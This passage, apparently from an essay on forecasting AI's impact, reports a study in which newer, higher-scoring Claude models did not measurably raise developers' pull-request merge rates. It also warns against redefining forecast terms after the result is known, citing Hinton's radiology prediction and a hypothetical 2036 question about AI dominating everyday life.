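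Higher benchmark scores may also change little in practice. Hua examined five occasions in 2026 when developers, 1,208 in all, moved to a newer Claude model. The newer models scored higher on a standard coding benchmark, but the share of pull requests merged within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2). The newer models may still have been more useful. About 95% of pull requests were already getting merged, which left little room for improvement, and in a related sample the developers had merged nearly all of the work themselves. Developers could also have used the better models to attempt harder tasks.

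A final mistake would be to decide what "dominate" meant after seeing the result. Years after his radiology forecast, Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis, which made the forecast look much better. In 2036, one person could cite near-universal use of chat assistants as proof that AI dominates everyday life, while another could cite families still choosing their own dinners as proof that it doesn't. Both could be describing the same country accurately. Anyone judging the question can avoid this by keeping to the definition, thresholds and date chosen in advance, even if they later seem badly chosen.
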